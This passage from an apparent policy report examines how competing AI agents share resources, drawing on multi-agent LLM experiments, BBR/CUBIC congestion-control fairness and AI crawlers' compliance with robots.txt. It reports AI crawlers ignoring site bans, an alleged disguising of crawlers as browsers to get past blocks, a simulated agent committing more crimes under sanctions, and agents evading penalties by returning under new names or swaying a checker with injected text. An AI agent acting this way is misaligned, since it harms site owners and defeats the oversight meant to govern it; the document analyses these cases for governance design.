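The gap in cooperation between reasoning and other models may since have closed because the other models now defect too. In *CoopEval*, which Guzman Piedrahita co-wrote, recent models defected in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reasoned first. Other 2026 experiments suggest that peer punishment is poorly suited to language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that it did not increase cooperation among Qwen 2.5 models of any size tested. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human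 behavioural distributions*, it lowered contributions in four of the nine models compared. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents wrote their own rules in 30 trials and never proposed that members pay to punish one another, preferring penalties applied by a central overseer.

A complaints court may not help either. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents trade goods under eight sets of rules. Honest agents earned 1,209 points with no enforcement, 852 with a court and 685 when agents could pay to punish. A victim paid 1 point to file a complaint and received 3 if it won, but lost another 2 if the court found the complaint false. Filing therefore raised a victim's expected score if the chance of winning was above 60%. Agents rarely filed, even though the court could check a public record of trades. Honest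 agents earned the most, 1,556 points, under voluntary mediation, in which a neutral party carries out the trade so that neither side can cheat. Each figure comes from a single run, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

### Offenders that penalties do not deter

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of ten Grok agents that could steal, threaten, punch and set fires. Without enforcement, the agents committed 191 crimes over five runs. When agents could report crimes and have offenders sanctioned, they committed 267. When signed records made every valid report provable, they committed 260.

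One agent, called Anchor, accounts for the increase. Its assigned personality included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated a report as more conflict. The other nine agents committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with enforcement and 9 with the signed records, so the threat of enforcement may have deterred them. After proven reports, offenders also committed 61 crimes against the agents that had reported them.

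Anagnou and Salge say an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened. By that test, Anchor apparently had no stake in avoiding sanctions. Removal stops such an agent even if it doesn't care about being removed. Ye and Steinhardt didn't tell agents who had reported whom, which made it hard to retaliate against a reporter.

### Who runs the mechanism, and who judges?

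Ye and Steinhardt assume a neutral platform. In a further experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the system. An honest host prevented all crime. A cheating host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation kept a copy of the record and checked each action itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in 10 runs.

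Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a record system they had designed themselves, using agents that all ran on the same model and had no means of attacking the system. The more basic limit is that such a record works only for questions that can be checked mechanically, such as whether an agent exceeded its allowance of requests to a server, and not for questions such as whether an advertisement is misleading.

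Punishing reported violations requires a judge that rival developers all accept. Ye and Steinhardt's checker reads the accused agent's public actions and the accuser's stated reason, both written by agents with an interest in the verdict. Either could include text meant to sway the checker, and the experiments did not test this attack. If one developer supplied the checker, its competitors would also have grounds to suspect bias.

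### Returning under a new name

The experiments allowed no newcomers, and Ye and Steinhardt leave changing populations to future work. On an open platform, an agent could escape a removal or a bad score by returning as a new copy. An agent with three false reports needs 36 accurate ones to get back to a score of 2/3, the score a newcomer starts with.

Starting newcomers at 1/3 would halve the value of a new name, since a newcomer would then have to report twice to trigger a check. Honest newcomers would also find it harder to report an established agent, which would benefit the companies already there.

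The alternative is to attach the score to the developer. That requires proof of who runs each agent, which websites also need when they decide which crawlers to admit. It also pools the mistakes of all the developer's agents. If a company's agents file 1,000 reports and 5% are wrong, the escalating formula gives the whole company a score of 0.20, as calculated earlier. Counting every false report three times, without escalation, would give it 0.86, but the company could then file up to one false report in seven and still keep a newcomer's standing.

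## Internet traffic and web crawlers: restraint without a regulator

The experimental platforms had a mechanism that could remove an agent for breaking the rules, but most of the internet does not. Rival companies' software has still shared the internet's links since the late 1980s, largely because each sender voluntarily slows down when a link is full. Website owners also ask crawlers, the programs that download pages automatically, to limit what they do, with much less consistent results.

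### How a sender slows down

Computers send data over the internet in small packets. When packets from several senders need the same link, a router holds them in a queue and usually forwards them in order of arrival. If the queue is full, the router discards new packets. Philip, Seshan and colleagues point out in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* that such a router does nothing to divide the link equally. A sender that transmits twice as fast as its neighbour gets twice as much of the link.

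If every sender transmitted data as fast as it could, the network would spend much of its capacity on packets that never arrive. Something like this happened in October 1986, when the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, California, a few hundred metres apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson, who worked at one of the sites, developed a remedy called congestion control. The sender's software treats a lost packet as a sign that the link is full, and slows down.

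In the classic version of congestion control, a sender adds a fixed amount to its rate after each round trip, which is the time it takes for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return. When it loses a packet, it halves its rate. Suppose a link carries 100 packets per round trip, and sender A sends 70 while sender B sends 20. Both add one packet per round trip, so the gap between them stays at 50. Once their total exceeds 100, both lose packets and halve their rates, which cuts the gap to 25. After five such losses, the gap is below 2. Chiu and Jain proved in 1989 that senders using this method end up with equal rates if they have the same round-trip time and lose packets at the same moment.

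The method doesn't require senders to exchange messages or know how many others there are, but it is easy to exploit. If A stops halving its rate, B's cuts free up capacity that A can take. For years this hardly mattered, because almost every computer used the same algorithm, Reno, which came with the operating system.

An algorithm can also fall out of use if it yields too much capacity to its rivals. Vegas, proposed in 1994, kept delays shorter than Reno did and shared links well with other Vegas senders. But it got very little capacity when it competed with Reno, so engineers abandoned it.

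### Google's BBR meets CUBIC

Linux later replaced Reno with CUBIC, which also slows down when it loses packets but regains speed faster. In 2016, Google introduced BBR, an algorithm that estimates the available bandwidth and the round-trip time with an empty queue, then sends at the estimated rate. Its first version largely ignored losses because radio interference can cause them even when the link has room.

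In an early Google test, one BBR connection shared a link with one CUBIC connection and took 40% of it, less than an equal share. But when other researchers added more CUBIC connections, the BBR connection still took about 40%. With 16 CUBIC connections, each got less than 4% of the link, although an equal share would have been 5.9%.

*Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) explains how BBR takes bandwidth from CUBIC connections. BBR regularly tests for spare capacity by sending 25% faster than its estimate of the available bandwidth. On a full link, this makes every connection lose packets. The CUBIC connections slow down, but BBR doesn't, and it raises its estimate because more of its data got through. It stops gaining only when it reaches a limit on its unacknowledged data in the network, which Google had added merely as a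 safety measure.

The cap is twice BBR's estimated bandwidth multiplied by its estimated round-trip time. Let c be the link's capacity, q the length of a long, full queue, and p the combined share of the CUBIC connections.

1. BBR estimates its bandwidth as what the others leave, (1 − p)c.
2. About every ten seconds, it almost stops sending so that it can measure the round trip with an empty queue. But the CUBIC packets are still there and fill pq of the queue, so BBR measures a delay of pq/c.
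3. The cap is therefore 2 × (1 − p)c × pq/c, or 2p(1 − p)q.
4. BBR's own packets take up (1 − p)q. This equals the cap when p = ½.

BBR therefore stops at half the link, and its pauses for measurement reduce its average share further. The calculation doesn't include the number of CUBIC connections, so BBR had no way to make room for more of them. To test the explanation, Ware and colleagues doubled the cap. BBR then took 75% of the queue, as the model had predicted.

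Google's one-against-one test was accurate but could not reveal the problem. Google introduced a second version of BBR in 2019, partly to make it fairer to other algorithms, and a third in 2023.

### The later versions

Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, tested all three versions of BBR. Against a single CUBIC connection, the first version took more than its fair share when the router's queue was short and less when it was long. The second took less than its share in both cases. The third came close to a fair share with short queues but took less with long ones.

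They also discuss a study that found the opposite, that the third version dominated CUBIC when the queue was short. They think the difference comes from distance. The other study used a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, compared with their 30 to 40, and CUBIC takes longer to recover from a loss when round trips are long. An algorithm's fairness can therefore depend on how far the data travels.

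How BBR shares a link also depends on other conditions. In *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025), the first version of BBR nearly starved CUBIC, and the second left capacity unused. The third alternated with CUBIC, one rising towards 7.5 megabits per second while the other fell to 2 or 3. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) attributes a similar alternation to BBR's remeasuring of the round-trip time, and calculates limits on how unequal the shares can become. *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet* (2026) found that the third version didn't persistently take too much over satellite links, although how fairly two connections using it shared capacity depended on which started first. In tests for *2BRobust* (2026), CUBIC took 60% to 75% of the link when competing with an improved third version while both senders were short of processor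 time.

Google's revisions therefore seem to have fixed the original fault, and the newest version now often loses out. But *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) reports that the first version is still widely used, though CUBIC remains the most common algorithm. Google can update its own servers but not those of other companies that adopted BBR in 2016.

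### A rule for each connection

Congestion control limits each connection, but a company can open as many connections as it likes. In *Prudentia*, Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real services, using a testbed that runs two live services at once over the same link and compares what each gets with its max-min fair share. Across pairs of video and file-transfer services, the losing service got 72% of its fair share on average.

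The worst offender was Mega, a file-sharing service that downloads each file over as many as five BBR connections. If every connection got an equal share, Mega would get five-sixths of the link when competing with a service that used one connection. On a 50-megabit-per-second link, a competing download from Microsoft's OneDrive got only 16% of its fair share, or about 4 megabits per second. Mega also wasted capacity. It fetched five pieces of a file at once and waited for all of them before starting the next five, so its traffic came in bursts. OneDrive slowed down at each burst and couldn't recover before the next, which left more than 15% of the link unused.

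YouTube also used BBR but was among the least aggressive services tested, because its video player is designed to keep the picture steady rather than reach the highest possible speed. Services competing with it on a slower link got 117% of their fair share on average. Testing only the congestion control algorithm would not have revealed this difference. Similarly, testing only a language model would not reveal how an agent's other software uses it.

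Many operators were surprised by their own results. Many of the unfair outcomes occurred only between particular pairs of services, and the researchers found no way to identify them except by testing every pair. This takes about two weeks for 12 services. At the same speed, testing every pair of 100 AI agents would take more than two years, and the developers would have updated most of the agents by then.

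### Why most companies hold back

Philip, Seshan and colleagues give several reasons large companies still invest in sharing fairly. A company that opens many connections needs them to share well with each other. It also wants to avoid bad publicity and expects competitors to treat its traffic as it treats theirs. This last reason fits the repeated games described earlier, because a few large companies share millions of links every day.

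Some incentives work against restraint. Companies reward engineers for making their own service faster, and a change that slows a competitor down may go unnoticed. Mega had not fixed its problem when Philip, Seshan and colleagues wrote their paper. They suggest that some operators, such as Mega, which has its roots in online piracy, may not care about avoiding conflict with other services.

Nobody is responsible for checking compliance. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's technical standards, but the charter in IETF's *Congestion Control Working Group (ccwg) Internet Drafts* excludes assessing whether any particular software complies with them. The group gives rivals somewhere to agree on a design. For example, employees of Google and Meta co-wrote *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), a draft specification intended for experimental use.

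Philip, Seshan and colleagues propose voluntary audits in which a company commits to a standard of fairness to aim for, a minimum share for competitors, and a deadline for fixing violations. For example, it might promise to act within 180 days if a competitor using a common algorithm gets less than 25% of its fair share. The audit would help to distinguish a mistake from negligence but, unlike approval of a radio before sale, would not keep a harmful product off the market.

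Another remedy is for the network to divide bandwidth itself instead of relying on senders. Routers can divide a link equally by giving each sender its own queue. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (2024) observes that companies increasingly ignore the traditional norm, and proposes a way to divide bandwidth that doesn't depend on senders' algorithms and fits existing commercial arrangements. Network operators would then have to pay for equipment that enforces the division.

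### A request that crawlers can ignore

A website's owner can publish a file called robots.txt with instructions for crawlers. Web developers began using these files in 1994, and the IETF made the format a standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. A rule names a crawler, or all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site it may or may not visit. Many files also ask crawlers to wait a minimum time between requests. The standard doesn't cover this instruction, although the rate of requests matters most to an overloaded server.

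The file also cannot enforce its rules. They take effect only if a crawler requests the file, reads it and complies, and the crawler supplies the name that determines which rules apply. The standard states that the rules are not a form of access control. Ignoring them may still have legal consequences, according to research summarised in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025).

A crawler also has less reason for restraint than an ordinary sender. A sender that overloads a link loses some of its own packets, but a crawler that overloads a website can visit thousands of other sites if it has to wait for pages. The website's owner pays for the extra capacity.

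### Which crawlers comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance on a busy website at their university. They first recorded crawlers' normal behaviour, then put up three increasingly strict robots.txt files for two weeks each. The first requested 30 seconds between visits, the second allowed only one section of the site, and the third banned crawlers from every page. Eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two. The table gives the percentage of visits that complied.

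| Crawler | Promised to obey | 30-second wait | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

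Across all types of crawler, average compliance fell from 62% under the wait rule to 31% under the single-section rule and 26% under the full ban. The 62% overstates the effect of the wait rule, because many crawlers already waited that long before being asked. Promises still had some value, since four of the five crawlers in the table whose owners had promised to obey stayed away completely when banned.

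Some of the failures may not be deliberate. In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 crawlers never requested robots.txt. Google's guideline is to check the file every 24 hours, but fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week. Impostors also distort the figures, since anyone can send requests under the name GPTBot. The tests covered a single website in early 2025, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere or now.

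### Heavy loads and a disputed disguise

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. These programs accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them, while crawlers work through everything, including obscure pages that only the central data centres hold.

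In August 2025, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed and banned all crawlers from them. When it asked Perplexity's service about these sites, it got detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, sites that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers then received requests from undeclared addresses that were labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User stopped crawling sites that banned it.

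Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. It also argued that its assistant isn't a crawler, because the assistant fetches a page only when a user's question requires it and doesn't store the page to train models.

Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it benefits from publicity about bad ones. But misattributed traffic wouldn't explain how Perplexity's service could describe new, unlisted pages. Perplexity's second argument is stronger, because it concerns whether the ban should have applied at all.

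### What website owners can do

Website owners have several ways to go beyond a request, and each puts the cost on different people.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking by name or address | The site, and people who are blocked by mistake | Crawlers that identify themselves | Crawlers that change name or address |
| Rate limits | The site, and people who share an address | Rapid requests from one source | Requests spread over many addresses |
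| Proof of work | Every visitor's device | Cheap mass crawling by anonymous programs | Crawlers that pay for the computation |
| Signed identity | Crawler operators, and sites that check signatures | Impostors | Crawlers that stay anonymous |
| Payment per crawl | Crawler operators | Free use by crawlers that identify themselves | Anything that passes for a human visitor |
| Stated preferences | Almost nobody | Misunderstandings | Any crawler that ignores them |

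Many sites now block AI crawlers by default. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking them on new customers' websites unless the owner chose to let them in. But some owners want AI search services to find their sites, and *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites a study that found a small but growing number of sites explicitly inviting AI crawlers.

Rate limits are older and address the load directly. When a client sends too many requests, a web server can answer with error code 429 and say how long to wait. This signals overload, as a lost packet does on a network link, but a crawler can ignore it without losing anything it already has. A crawler with 1,000 addresses can also obey a limit of one request a second per address and still send 1,000 requests a second.

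Proof of work requires a visitor's browser to solve a small mathematical puzzle before the page loads. Anubis, a free program released in 2025, made this method popular with small sites. If the puzzle takes one second, a reader hardly notices, but a crawler that solves one for each of 10 million pages needs about 2,800 hours of processor time. At an assumed 5 cents an hour, that costs only $140, which would not stop a large AI company. The puzzle is more useful when each solution gives access to a limited number of pages, because a crawler must then solve another puzzle whenever it takes a new identity.

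Digital signatures prevent one crawler from posing as another. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, a crawler signs each request, and the website checks the signature against a key that the operator has published. A competitor that copies the name GPTBot still can't produce OpenAI's signature. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists such signatures among the steps a company can take on its own, even where nobody enforces them. It reports that in August 2026 there was still no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials.

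Sites can charge crawlers only if they can identify and block them, since operators have no reason to pay for pages their crawlers can take anonymously. Cloudflare began a private trial in July 2025 in which a site sets a price per request and a crawler either agrees to pay or gets an error message. A price could give crawler operators a reason to consider the load they cause, but it also favours the richest AI companies, as bidding did in the FCC experiment. Payment by agents is further along in online shopping, where Mastercard launched its system for agent purchases in Australia in January 2026.

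A site owner may welcome a search engine but object to AI training, and robots.txt can only admit or exclude a crawler by name. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group to standardise a vocabulary for such preferences. Cloudflare went ahead with its own version, a line in robots.txt that states separate preferences for search, for use in AI answers and for training. In November 2026, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* described Cloudflare's plan to add such a line to the files it manages for customers. The line makes an owner's wishes clearer, but crawlers can ignore it as easily as the rest of the file.

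### When an agent acts for one person

Perplexity's argument matters more as people send agents to read, compare and buy for them. If a person may open a page in a browser, it seems odd to forbid them to ask a program to open it. A ban would also let a website decide which software its visitors use. Google and Perplexity both say that their programs generally ignore robots.txt when fetching pages at a user's request. OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT-User would obey the file but later said that the rules may not apply, because a user starts the request.

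One argument for binding these agents is that they can put more load on a site than people with browsers do. Suppose a site has 1 million visitors a day who read two pages each. If a tenth of them send agents instead, and each agent opens 30 pages, the site has to serve 4.8 million pages a day, up from 2 million. In Kim and colleagues' data, ChatGPT-User made about one-fortieth as many visits as Applebot but downloaded almost five times as much. Another argument is that a company could describe ordinary crawling as a service to users, and a website couldn't check.

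It makes sense to treat bans on training and limits on speed differently. A ban on training need not apply to an agent that reads a page to answer one person's question. A speed limit should apply to every automated program, because a request puts the same load on the server whoever it is for. Agents would also have to identify themselves as agents, which their developers will resist if websites use that information to block the agents.

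### What agent protocols leave out

AI companies have also created protocols that let agents and other software communicate. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets an agent publish a description of its abilities, accept tasks from other agents and report its progress on them.

Protocols such as MCP and A2A specify how to make a request but have few rules for handling too many requests. The 2025 version of MCP requires servers to limit how often agents use a tool, but it doesn't specify how to divide that limit among agents from different companies. An agent that receives a task under A2A can reject it, but the protocol has no rule for who goes first, no record of who has already had a turn and no penalty for asking too often. Many agents told to wait can also return at the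 same moment unless they randomize how long they wait.

Each server's developer therefore has to supply the missing rules. According to Reid and colleagues, these developers increasingly use AI, and signs of AI authorship in MCP servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Coding agents may therefore be setting many of the limits that other agents face.

### A framework for agents from different organisations

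Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, for example as members of a marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no authority governs them all. The same agent can need different safeguards in each setting.

They argue that voluntary restraint doesn't work for shared resources in the second setting, because a company whose agents hold back will lose out to companies whose agents don't. They recommend that the organisations agree on usage limits and test their agents together in a simulation. The platform can then apply quotas or prices, and slow or pause all agents if total use gets too high.

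Congestion control is a partial counterexample to the framework's prediction, since voluntary restraint has kept the internet working for decades. But it had advantages that AI agents may lack. The same algorithm came installed on almost every computer, senders that overloaded a link also hurt themselves, and the largest companies had to keep dealing with one another. Web crawlers have few of these advantages, and their record fits the prediction better.

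Reid and colleagues' framework recommends that the platform keep secret the level of use that triggers a slowdown, so that agents can't stay just below it. This conflicts with what made congestion control succeed. An honest agent can't respect a limit it doesn't know. A platform could publish each company's quota and keep only the emergency threshold secret.

On the open internet, no platform can impose quotas. A company can limit its own agents' requests and spending, but its competitors don't have to do the same. Websites could set limits for each company instead of each agent, but they would need to know which agents have the same owner. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. Reid and colleagues compare the missing infrastructure to Let's Encrypt, which made secure web connections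 nearly universal by issuing free certificates automatically. They suggest that a government-funded standards body could do the same for agents, but none has taken this on so far.
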